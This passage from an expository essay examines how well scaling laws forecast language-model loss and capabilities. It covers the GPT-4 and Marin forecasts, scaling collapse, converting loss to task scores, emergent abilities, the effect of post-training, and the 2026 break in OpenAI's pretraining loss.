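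The best-known successful extrapolation is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of models trained the same way as GPT-4 but with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, OpenAI used the fit, and no partial results from the run, to predict the model's final loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI describes the prediction as highly accurate and shows GPT-4 on the curve, but gives no figure for the error.

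The GPT-4 forecast supports a power law with a floor rather than a pure power law. Ferbach and colleagues re-fit OpenAI's graph and estimated a floor of 0.92 bits per word, with an exponent of 0.120 for the loss above it, compared with 0.067 for a pure power law. A straight line through the small models would have predicted too low a loss for GPT-4.

Later studies measured the error of their forecasts. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a law to models of particle-physics data, using ten compute budgets and 136 combinations of budget and model size. The researchers then trained five more models, with up to 113 times the largest compute in the fit. The forecasts were off by 0.26% on average and 0.66% at most. The Marin team's advance forecast for Delphi was off by an average of 0.018 nats over seven runs, at 3, 33 and 333 times the largest fitted budget. According to *Meta Models*, an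 ordinary Chinchilla fit to the same small runs was off by 0.149 nats, about eight times as much. The TabPFN correction reduced the average error to 0.009 nats, but its designers already had the results of the large runs, so it is weaker evidence than an advance forecast.

Published successes may also give too favourable a picture, because a laboratory can keep quiet about forecasts that fail. Publishing forecasts before training prevents this. Liang (2026) describes such a case in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*. Before training a model with 129 billion parameters, the Marin team published a predicted loss of 2.252. The finished model's loss was lower, which is an error in the law just as much as a higher loss would have been.

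Choshen and colleagues give a better idea of how ordinary forecasts perform, because they did not pick only successful ones. They collected losses from 485 published models and fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws, all of the Chinchilla form. When they predicted the loss of the largest model in a family, the lowest error they could typically get was about 4%. Much of that error may be unavoidable, since training the same model from different random starts can change its loss by up to 3.5%.

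Some forecasts were much worse. In one experiment, they took the constants for model size from an earlier study and estimated only the others from the new family. For the OPT family, their forecast of the 175-billion-parameter model's loss was off by 37% when they extrapolated from 8.7 billion parameters, 25% from 13 billion and 15% from 30 billion. Assuming that the large model would be no better than the best small one gave an average error of 18% across all families, so a scaling law with borrowed constants can forecast worse than using no law. More complicated formulas do not guarantee small errors either. Zhao and Ren report average errors of 5.9% on held-out Pythia models and 10.2% on the versions trained on text without duplicates.

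Forecast errors can distinguish between formulas that would all count as power laws. *Skaling* refitted several of them to the Farseer runs that used less compute, then predicted the results of the 112 that used the most. Its own formula had an average error of 0.6%, about a quarter of the Chinchilla formula's. The Chinchilla formula's error was highest, at 3.5%, on models with close to the best ratio of text to parameters, which laboratories most want to predict.

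### How much a correct forecast excludes

A run far beyond the fitted range is a sensitive test because the gap between a line and a bent curve grows with the square of the distance. In the seven-run ladder above, with 5% noise, the estimated bend was only one standard error from zero. If we add one run with 1,000 times the compute of the largest, the line overestimates that run's excess loss by 56%, which is 4.5 standard errors after allowing for the line's uncertainty.

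A successful prediction rules out more rival curves the more accurate it is. An earlier table listed six curves that stay within about 3% of one another over three decades. Suppose the power law is correct, with a known floor of 1.7 and an excess loss of 1.3y, and a new run at 1,000 times the largest compute confirms its prediction of 1.81. The power law with a cutoff would have predicted 1.70, and the stretched exponential and the log-quadratic would both have predicted 1.77, so a measurement accurate to 1% would count against all three. But the logistic curve and the broken power law would both have predicted 1.79, which the same measurement could barely distinguish from 1.81. With an error of 4%, which Choshen and colleagues found to be typical, the run would exclude only the power law with a cutoff.

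One successful forecast mainly constrains the average slope between the fitted runs and the forecast run. If a prediction four orders of magnitude beyond the fitted compute is accurate to 1%, the average slope over that range was within about 0.001 of the predicted slope. The slope could still have been changing, with a steeper start offsetting a shallower end, and extending the law further depends on the slope at the end. Held-out runs at several scales, as in Delphi, are therefore more informative than a single run at the largest scale. They also narrow the range of near-optimal fits like those Mlodozeniec and Frei studied.

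A straight line can pass this test even if the true curve has a small bend that matters later. In the seven-run example, with a bend of c = 0.004, the forecast for the distant run would still be within two standard errors. After another thousandfold increase in compute, the same line would predict an excess loss about two-thirds too high, and would overstate the compute needed for a given excess loss by a factor of more than 20. A forecast that succeeds over three decades of compute is good evidence for extrapolating perhaps one decade further, but much weaker evidence for extrapolating another three.

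### Scaling collapse

All the checks so far use one loss per run, or a few. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* uses the whole training curve. The researchers trained transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters to predict the next part of an image or the next move in a game of chess, and other networks on an artificial task. Each model trained for its own compute-optimal length. They then rescaled every curve so that training ran from 0 to 1 and the excess loss ended at 1:

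ℓ(x) = (loss after a fraction x of training − E) / (final loss − E)

After this rescaling, the curves for models of different sizes fell almost exactly on top of one another, which the researchers call scaling collapse. When the learning rate decayed to zero, the curves matched even more closely. Over as much as the last half of training, the differences between sizes were smaller than the variation in one model's excess loss from one random start to another. This is possible because dividing by a run's own final loss cancels much of the random variation that affects the whole run.

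The Chinchilla formula shows how collapse can come about. At the compute-optimal point, the penalty for limited data is always α/β times the penalty for limited size. If the loss during a run also follows the formula, then

ℓ(x) = ((α/β) x^(−β) + 1) / (α/β + 1)

The ratio of a model's excess loss after a tenth of its training to its final excess loss doesn't depend on the model's size. With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the ratio is about 1.5.

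The researchers also prove that, conversely, exact collapse requires the compute-optimal frontier to be a power law once a constant has been subtracted. On a log-log plot of each run's excess loss against compute, rescaling a curve only shifts it. So if all the rescaled curves coincide, the original curves have the same shape and, in particular, the same slope at the end of training. The frontier touches each model's curve at that model's compute-optimal point without crossing it, so the two have the same slope there. Since that slope is the same for every model, the frontier has a constant slope, which only a power law has.

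Conversely, a power-law frontier guarantees only that the rescaled curves have the same slope at the end of training. They could still differ earlier, so a straight frontier alone would not lead us to expect a collapse over most of training. The floor is also more constrained than in an ordinary fit, because the same constant has to make whole curves line up. When the researchers subtracted values far from the fitted floor, the collapse disappeared.

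Collapse can also reveal mistakes that hardly affect the final losses. In the chess experiments, the best amount of data grew as model size to the power 1.02. Changing the exponent to 1.2 made the scaling law only slightly worse but clearly separated the rescaled curves. In the artificial task, using the same learning rate for every width separated the curves even among small models whose final losses were practically identical. A failed collapse may therefore mean that the recipe was badly scaled, and is not by itself evidence against a power law.

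The evidence covers less than a hundredfold range of compute, because model sizes varied only eightfold and data grew in proportion. The curves coincide only to within the noise, so the slope could still change slightly. The researchers did not test ordinary text. Their proof also assumes that each model's curve continues smoothly past its compute-optimal point. That assumption may fail when the learning rate reaches zero at the end of training, so the proof does not cover the schedules that produced the closest collapse.

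## From loss to capability

Even if a scaling law passes all of these tests and correctly predicts the loss of a model with a thousand times the compute, a forecaster still has to work out whether a model with a loss of 1.81 can fix a software bug or pass a chemistry exam. The fifth premise of the forecasting argument covers this step: it says that a model with the predicted loss will have the capability in question. Some forecasters skip this step by plotting capability against compute directly. They then need a scale for capability, and their choice of scale can determine whether the plot is straight.

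### Choosing a scale

Accuracy cannot follow a rising power law for long, because it can't exceed 100%. The table gives results for an invented test on which the odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) grow as the square root of compute. The index score is 130 + 10 ln(odds).

| Compute x | Odds | Accuracy | Error rate | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
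| 1 | 0.10 | 9.1% | 90.9% | 107.0 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 24.0% | 76.0% | 118.5 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 130.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.16 | 76.0% | 24.0% | 141.5 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 90.9% | 9.1% | 153.0 |

On log-log axes, the odds form a straight line with a slope of 0.5. Accuracy flattens, with its local slope falling from 0.42 to 0.08, and a power law through its first two values would predict 167% at x = 1,000. The error rate falls more and more steeply. People could describe the same test answers as a power law, a slowdown or an acceleration, depending on which column they plot.

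A suitable scale can turn any steadily rising results into a straight line. If the score is S = f(x), then plotting f⁻¹(S) against x gives a straight line on log-log axes, because f⁻¹(S) is just x. A straight line is therefore informative only if the researcher had another reason for choosing the scale. The error rate is a natural choice when every mistake takes the same effort to correct. Choosing the scale before the larger training runs also helps, because nobody can then adjust it to fit their results.

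Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses the logarithm of METR's time horizons, which measure how long skilled humans take on tasks that a model completes half the time. The stated reason is that the logarithm makes progress approximately linear. That makes sense for a study looking for departures from a trend, but the trend is then straight partly because of that choice.

Capability indices, which pool many tests, have a different problem. For an index of mathematical ability, Epoch AI assumes that a model of ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

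1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. For a question with a = 1 and b = 0, θ is the natural logarithm of the odds. Epoch AI then rescales θ so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, to match its general index, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method behind the general index, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes, does not assume anything about how capability changes with time or compute. A straight line on a plot of that index against the logarithm of compute would therefore not be built in. But the value of a point still depends on the S-shaped curve in the formula, and a different S-curve might fit the same answers about as well while stretching the top of the scale.

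Putting such an index on a logarithmic axis makes little sense, because its zero is arbitrary. Subtracting 100 from every index score in the table changes nothing of substance, yet it raises the log-log slope between x = 1 and x = 10 from 0.04 to 0.42. When such an index rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, the odds, rather than the index, follow a power law.

### Predicting in two steps

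Early attempts to forecast task scores worked directly from compute, model size or data, and the relation was often noisy, according to Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. Many researchers now go through the loss instead. They first fit loss to compute, with a formula such as L = E + K C^(−γ). They then fit the task score to the loss, using models for which they have measured both. One common formula for this is

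score = b + a e^(cL)

When a is positive and c is negative, b is roughly the score from guessing, and the score rises faster and faster as the loss falls. To forecast a larger model's score, the researcher puts that model's predicted loss into this formula.

Predicting task performance from loss works because models with the same pretraining loss tend to do about equally well on tasks, even if one is larger and the other was trained on more text. Lourie and colleagues cite three earlier studies that found this. Some researchers instead use the loss on the text of the correct answers, which is closer to the task.

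Errors from both fits end up in the forecast. If g is the true relation between loss and score, then for small errors

error in score ≈ g′(L) × (error in predicted loss) + (error in the fitted g at that loss)

The slope g′ can be steep. For example, if a model with loss L scores 1/(1 + e^(20(L − 1.8))) on a task, it gets 1.8% of the questions right at a loss of 2.0, 12% at 1.9, and 50% at 1.8. If the scaling law predicts a loss of 1.764 for a larger model whose true loss will be 1.80, an error of 2%, the forecast score is 67% instead of 50%. If the researcher also uses the small models to estimate the curve's midpoint and gets 1.83 instead of 1.80, the forecast rises to 79%. With an estimate of 1.77, the two errors would nearly cancel and the forecast would be 53%, but the researcher can't know in advance whether they will.

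The midpoint is hard to locate from small models alone. On a test of 100 questions, a model with a loss of 2.0 gets about two right and a model with a loss of 2.1 usually gets none, so a series of models that stops at a loss of 2.0 provides almost no information about the steep part of the curve.

Uncertainty about the loss floor makes the predicted score uncertain even on gentler curves. Suppose that the score on four-choice questions at loss L is 0.25 + 0.2 e^(−2(L − 2)), so a model with a loss of 2.0 scores 45%. In the earlier example, floors of 1.6, 1.7 and 1.8 all fitted the same four runs to within about 0.4%. With those floors, unlimited compute would bring the score to 70%, 61% and 55% respectively.

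### How often task scores follow a simple law

Lourie and colleagues examined how often loss predicts a model's score on a task. They used results that Samir Gadre and colleagues had published in 2024, which covered 46 tasks and language models of different sizes trained on several collections of text. They looked for tasks where plotting the score against a simple transformation of the loss, such as its exponential, gave close to a straight line. Scores improved in this smooth and predictable way on only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%.

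The other 28 tasks fell into five groups. In the first, inverse scaling, scores got worse as the loss improved. In the second, nonmonotonic scaling, scores changed direction, so a line fitted to the small models could point the wrong way. Scores in the third group improved overall but were too scattered for a fitted line to be of much use, and scores in the fourth showed no clear trend. In the last group, which Lourie and colleagues call breakthrough scaling, scores followed an S-shaped curve like the one in the example above and were hard to extrapolate from the flat part.

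The 39% describes only these tasks and models, and it depends partly on judgement because the paper gives no numerical threshold for a close fit. It also does not estimate how many tasks larger models will improve on. The largest models in the Gadre study had about 7 billion parameters, and a task too hard for all the models in a study will show no trend even if much larger models can do it.

Lourie and colleagues found an example of a trend hidden by too narrow a range of losses. They compared the Gadre results with 200 checkpoints from DataDecide, a separate project whose models had between 20 million and 1 billion parameters. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the DataDecide models showed no trend. The trend was much clearer in the Gadre models, which covered a wider range of losses.

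Changes in the set-up had larger effects on other tasks. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores were nonmonotonic in the Gadre study but followed a clean scaling law in DataDecide. The two projects used different architectures and prompts, and a different number of answer choices for this test. On MMLU, scores rose in both projects, but the shape of the trend and the amount of noise differed considerably. Lourie and colleagues single out three of the ten tasks the projects had in common as showing different trends, including these two.

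The relationship between loss and benchmark score also depends on the text used to measure the loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, which is more varied. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible continuation, both groups lay on the same curve when the loss was measured on held-out C4 text. When the loss was measured on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models scored much higher than RedPajama models with the same loss. On CoQA, which tests answers to questions in a conversation, the choice of validation text determined which group scored higher at a given loss.

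This is probably because RedPajama contains a lot of code and C4 very little. A model trained on C4 needs to be stronger overall to reach the same loss on code, so at equal code loss it does better on tests in English. Only the horizontal axis changed, not the task scores. The same caution applies to OpenAI's published loss figures, which, as Cotra and Denain note, come from text in the company's codebase. These figures may be a good guide to progress in programming but a worse guide to other skills.

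### Evidence that task scores can be predictable

Several forecasts of task scores have nevertheless succeeded. OpenAI's GPT-4 report describes one for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. For each group, it assumed that

−mean(log(pass rate)) = αC^(−k)

where C is compute. This has the same form as the law that Brown and colleagues used for repeated attempts, with compute in place of the number of attempts. OpenAI fitted it to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and registered its predictions before GPT-4 finished training. They were accurate for most of the groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. Since OpenAI had chosen the scale beforehand, this is better evidence than a straight line found afterwards.

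In 2024, Meta predicted how accurately its Llama 3 models would answer a set of school science questions. It first predicted the loss on the correct answers, then converted that loss to accuracy with an S-shaped curve. The extrapolation covered four orders of magnitude of compute and slightly underestimated the score of the largest model, which had 405 billion parameters.

*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on several tasks. The small models used about 1% as much compute as the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models whose accuracy they were meant to predict. On four multiple-choice tasks, the predictions were within 2 percentage points of the true accuracy. On four others, often ones with scores that fluctuated more, the average error was 6.9 points. *Scaling Laws for Predicting Downstream Performance in LLMs*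 (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used models of up to 3 billion parameters and reported errors of 5% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 10% for one with 13 billion.

In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) argue for returning to a single step, predicting accuracy directly from compute. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens. With a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, the logarithm of accuracy followed a simple power law in compute on several popular tests. Their direct fits extrapolated better than the two-step method, and they attribute the difference to errors that compound across the two steps.

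These results are compatible with those of Lourie and colleagues. The successful forecasts mostly concern tasks on which small models already do better than chance, and they keep the training recipe and test format fixed. Gadre and colleagues had some success in forecasting the average over many tasks from runs that used a twentieth of the compute, even though most of the 46 tasks did not follow a regular trend individually. It is therefore reasonable to look for a law for a familiar multiple-choice test. A forecast is much harder to justify for a task that no small model can do, and the capabilities people worry about are often of this kind. Lourie and colleagues add that their finding describes current practice, and that better methods of measuring and fitting might make more tasks predictable.

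### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models performed near chance and larger ones did much better. They called these abilities emergent and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the small models. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the sudden improvements came from how the tasks were scored.

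Exact-match scoring gives no credit for a partly correct answer, so it can make steady progress look abrupt. If an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each right independently with probability p, it gets full marks with probability p^10. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the exact-match score goes from 0.1% to 2.8% to 35%, while a score for each token separately would rise steadily.

Their point about scoring has held up, but Lourie and colleagues note that some sudden improvements remain after a change of metric. A smoother metric also does not always help a forecaster, because a program with one wrong line may still fail to run. Someone who needs the whole answer to be right has a good reason to use the exact-match scale, and on that scale the improvement is sudden.

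### What training after pretraining changes

All of these forecasts treat the loss as a summary of how good a model is. That became harder to defend once laboratories put more effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems and training makes behaviour that earns a reward for good results more likely. Laboratories measure the pretraining loss before this stage, so it reflects none of the resulting gains.

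Kaplan's December 2026 article for Anthropic illustrates this with OpenAI's own models. It combines the losses that Pachocki had published two weeks earlier with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A Chinese report on the article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), lists the values:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
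| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the loss falls by 0.028 and the score rises by about 10 points. At that rate, a forecaster would have expected the 0.002 difference in loss between GPT-4o and o3 to change the score by less than one point.

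Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning, but the comparison cannot separate that effect from those of the other changes. Epoch AI points out that heavier reinforcement learning arrived in the same few months as models that write out their reasoning and use more inference compute. These effects are also hard to separate in principle, because reinforcement learning helps teach a model to use a long chain of reasoning well. How much each change contributed matters little for the link between loss and capability, because pretraining loss captures none of them.

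The size of the effect probably depends on the task. Epoch AI found that reasoning models jumped ahead on three measures that lean towards mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and rewards are easy to assign. There was no such jump on WeirdML, a test that allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, though there was also less data from before reasoning models. Adding the same correction for reinforcement learning to every forecast from loss would therefore overestimate the effect on some tasks and underestimate it on others.

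### What loss can still forecast

Kaplan still thinks that laboratories can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. According to 机器之心, he also considers loss a much better guide to capability than total training compute, because improved algorithms now achieve far more with the same compute. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that loss tends to give a lower bound on capabilities but not an upper one. A model with a low loss will usually be quite capable after ordinary further training, but we can't tell from the loss how much more reinforcement learning could add.

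Pachocki puts more weight on pretraining. He thinks the many other techniques in modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. This fits the OpenAI table if reinforcement learning mainly draws out abilities that the base model already had. A base model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts might solve it nearly every time after such training. But even on this view, the loss of GPT-4o's base model did not indicate that 22 more points were available.

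Anthropic's figures for its recent Claude models fit both accounts, though the losses are not comparable with OpenAI's.

| Claude model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
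| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Here a lower loss nearly always goes with a higher score. The one exception is the August internal model, which has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scores 1.6 points lower. The size of the gain is less predictable. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the loss fell by 0.002 and the score rose by 4.7 points, while from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2 the loss fell by 0.006 and the score rose by only 2.0. Post-training probably also improved over these months, so some of the rise in scores may be unrelated to the lower loss. The effect of post-training can be large, since the three older Sonnet models had the same loss of 0.279 but their scores differed by more than ten points.

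The link between loss and capability can also weaken when developers change how they pretrain. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan's examples include altering how the learning rate falls at the end of training, adding extra training objectives, and generating text by diffusion instead of token by token. Each could make the measured loss look worse without making the finished model weaker. He raises this as an objection to using loss as a limit on AI development, since a company could stay within such a limit at almost no commercial cost. It is equally a problem for forecasters, because a relation between loss and scores fitted to models trained one way may not apply to models trained another way.

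A capability forecast from a loss curve therefore has to specify the further training the model will receive. The difference in further training between GPT-4.5 and o3 mattered more than the difference in their loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, and concludes that nearly all of the progress over that period came from later training and the move to reasoning models. He mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for the new tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. That could affect comparisons with GPT-4, but not the comparison between GPT-4o and o3, which use the same tokenizer.

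## Trends across models and years

Forecasters who have no scaling ladder often plot released models instead, with training compute on one axis and loss, error rate or test score on the other. The points can lie as close to a straight line as those of a ladder. But from one released model to the next, developers usually improve the data, architecture and optimizer as well as adding compute, so the slope includes the effect of all these changes, not just of compute.

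### Two exponentials make a power law

Suppose that compute C grows exponentially with time t while an error rate y falls exponentially:

C = C₀ e^(ht) and y = y₀ e^(−gt)

The first equation gives t = ln(C/C₀)/h. Putting this into the second gives

y = y₀ (C/C₀)^(−g/h)

If the error rate falls exponentially over time at rate g while training compute grows exponentially at rate h, the error rate follows an exact power law in compute with exponent g/h, whatever caused it to fall. For example, if compute grows fourfold a year, h is ln 4, or about 1.39. If the error rate falls 30% a year, g is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36. The apparent exponent is then 0.26. The price of any product that fell by a constant percentage each year over the same period would also make a straight line against training compute on a log-log plot.

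Neither a check for curvature nor a held-out test on next year's model can detect the problem. The line is straight, and the new model will fall on it as long as both quantities keep changing at the same rates. The explanations lead to different forecasts only if the growth rate of compute changes. The table shows how much of today's error rate would remain after five years under three explanations of the same line. In the mixed case, a ladder of models trained with a fixed recipe would have an exponent of 0.15, and improvements to the recipe would cut the error rate by a further 14% a year.

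| What causes the fall | Compute grows fourfold a year | Compute doubles every year | Compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 17% | 41% | 100% |
| The recipe alone | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Both | 17% | 28% | 48% |

Economists and engineers faced this problem long before AI researchers did. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of a product falls as a power of the total number of units ever made. A generalized form of Moore's law says that cost falls exponentially with time. Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that if production grows exponentially, the two laws are indistinguishable. Which law holds still matters to governments, because buying more of a technology lowers its cost only under Wright's law.

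Béla Nagy and three colleagues tested the two laws in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), using cost and production data for 62 technologies. They fitted six formulas to the earlier part of each record and predicted the later part. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was almost as good, because production had grown roughly exponentially for most of the technologies.

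AI forecasters use compute and dates almost interchangeably. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods of predicting benchmark scores, some starting from compute and others from a model's release date. As long as compute keeps rising over time, either input can give a good forecast. A good forecast from compute is therefore weak evidence that compute caused the improvement.

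### How much the recipe has changed

The size of this problem depends on how fast recipes improve. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured this directly at small scale. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public collection of training text that represented the state of the art. They trained models using combinations of recipe and text, with up to 10^19 FLOPs each. They compared the models by average score on ten fairly easy tests, because losses aren't comparable between models trained on different text.

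At 10^19 FLOPs, the newer text helped as much as 12.0 times the compute, and the newer model recipes helped as much as 3.7 times the compute. The two improvements hardly depended on each other. Adding their separate effects accounted for 88% of the variation in scores.

If the two gains multiply, the full recipe became about 44 times more efficient in six years, or nearly twice as efficient every year. On a plot of released models against compute, all of that gain appears to come from compute. Suppose a ladder of models trained with a fixed recipe has an exponent of 0.15, compute grows fourfold a year, and recipes improve at roughly this rate. The line through the released models would have an exponent of about 0.22.

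The figure of 44 may not apply to frontier models. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection of text matters less for large models, which can also learn from mediocre text. They also think their comparison undervalues the work on model design, since much of that work kept large runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Those changes have little effect at 10^19 FLOPs, but at a much larger scale the older recipe might not train successfully without them, in which case the line fitted to its small runs would not apply.

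Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes how a company could measure efficiency gains at its own scale. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOPs in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. It then uses the 2025 recipe's scaling curve to estimate how much compute that recipe would have needed to match the new model. If the answer is 10^26 FLOPs, the new recipe is about 3.3 times as efficient.

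The figure of 10^26 FLOPs is an extrapolation to ten times the compute of the largest run with the old recipe. Suppose the company used a slope of 0.05 for the old curve, but the true slope was 0.04. The old recipe would have needed 1.8 × 10^26 FLOPs, and the gain would be 5.9. An estimate of progress in algorithms is therefore at least as uncertain as the scaling law behind it, including any ambiguity in how that law fits its ladder of training runs.

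The gain can also depend on scale. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a new architecture improves results as much as using 1.1 times the compute would at 10^20 FLOPs, and as much as 4 times the compute would at 10^25. If both architectures follow power laws towards the same floor, the new one must have an exponent about 11% larger. Its line would be steeper, but a test on small models would hardly show the difference.

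The best evidence that recipes matter for frontier models comes from Kaplan. In the article with Anthropic's loss curve, he attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOPs, and outsiders had usually overestimated their compute. Kaplan also thinks compute may be the most important input to AI research. The effects of compute and algorithms are therefore hard to separate even in principle, because a laboratory with less compute would run fewer experiments and probably improve its recipe more slowly.

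Errors in compute estimates also distort the plots. If the compute of released models actually spans a factor of 100, and the estimate for the newest one is four times too high, a true slope of 0.26 between the oldest and newest models will look like 0.20. A line fitted to public estimates may therefore give the wrong exponent even for the combined effect of compute and recipe.

### The break in OpenAI's loss

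OpenAI has published losses for 13 base models. Cotra and Denain, of the evaluation organization METR, fitted two connected straight lines to loss against release date, leaving out OpenAI's newest internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards.

The later line covers less than a year, and its steepness depends on the method. METR now describes the fall as four to ten times faster, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish summary of METR's recent work.

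Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. Take a power law with a floor, L = E + K C^(−γ), and let compute grow exponentially at the rate h. The loss above the floor then shrinks exponentially with time, and the loss falls at the rate

γh (L − E)

This rate drops as L approaches E. With γ = 0.15 and compute growing fourfold a year, each year's fall in L is about 19% smaller than the last. Under a pure power law with an exponent of 0.05, each year's fall also shrinks, but by about 7%. The fall speeds up only if compute grows faster or the recipe improves faster.

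A rough calculation shows how large the change must have been. Under a pure power law with an exponent of 0.05 and a starting loss of 0.90, a fall of 0.022 in a year corresponds to 1.6 times as much compute, and a fall of 0.156 to 45 times as much. With a floor of 0.5 and an exponent of 0.15, the two figures are 1.5 and 27. Neither exponent comes from OpenAI's code, and the floor is a guess, so only the rough size of these figures is meaningful. They also count recipe improvements as if they were extra compute.

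One possible cause is that AI systems have started to speed up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found evidence for this at another company. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI assistance. Readers can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

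gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation for OpenAI's break. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the research that had piled up, and then used compute that it had been unable to use before. The five or six months between that model and GPT-6.2 would leave time for further large runs, which outsiders think take three or four months each. gw doesn't claim to know that this is what happened, but considers it the null hypothesis and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

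The numbers are compatible with this explanation. Over nine months, the steeper line corresponds to roughly 10 to 16 times as much compute in the calculation above. If two years of delayed research made the recipe 3.5 times as efficient, the average rate Patel and Han found at small scale, three to five times as much compute would account for the rest. Averaging the two slopes from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to November 2026 gives a fall of about 0.05 a year, much smaller than 0.156.

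The results for individual models also provide some support. GPT-4.5, which was larger than its predecessors, had a clearly lower loss than GPT-4o even though it came out during the flat period. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5 had a loss similar to GPT-4.5's and that the renewed improvement began with GPT-5.3. Part of the steep fall may therefore be OpenAI's main line of models catching up with one expensive earlier model. But catching up can't explain a fall that continues for years, so the next few models should help show whether the acceleration is lasting.

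Anthropic's losses also fit the catch-up explanation fairly well. According to Techkoll, METR thinks these losses, like OpenAI's, fell faster in 2026, but less clearly. METR suggests this is partly because OpenAI's loss had been nearly flat in the years before, while Anthropic's kept falling. The sizes of the two falls cannot be compared directly because the companies used different text.

The break could also be partly an artefact of measurement, as the philosopher Toby Ord suspects. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI acknowledges it has little held-out data. All 13 models were tested on the same text, so much of the random error should cancel in comparisons between them. But a small sample of OpenAI's own code could still favour later models for reasons that have little to do with text in general.

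None of these explanations contradicts a power law in compute. A scaling law for one recipe does not predict how fast a company will buy chips or improve its methods. The forecast that loss would keep falling by 0.022 a year failed, and the premise at fault is premise 4 of the earlier forecasting argument, that the larger run will use a recipe comparable to the ladder's.

The same data can't confirm the power law either. If gw is right, the growth of compute changed during OpenAI's history, which is needed to separate the effect of compute from that of time. But the delayed research reached the new models together with the extra compute, so their effects can't be separated with these data. Separating them would require compute figures for all 13 models and two ladders over the same range of budgets, one with the 2025 recipe and one with the 2026 recipe. If both ladders gave straight lines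 after subtracting the floor, one below the other, the power law would have held within each recipe even though the recipe changed.

### Breaks in measures of capability

Measures of finished models' capabilities changed pace at a different time. In an analysis of models released up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index had risen 90% faster since April 2024 than before, and that growth in METR's time horizons had sped up by 40% in October 2024. OpenAI's pretraining loss was almost flat throughout those months.

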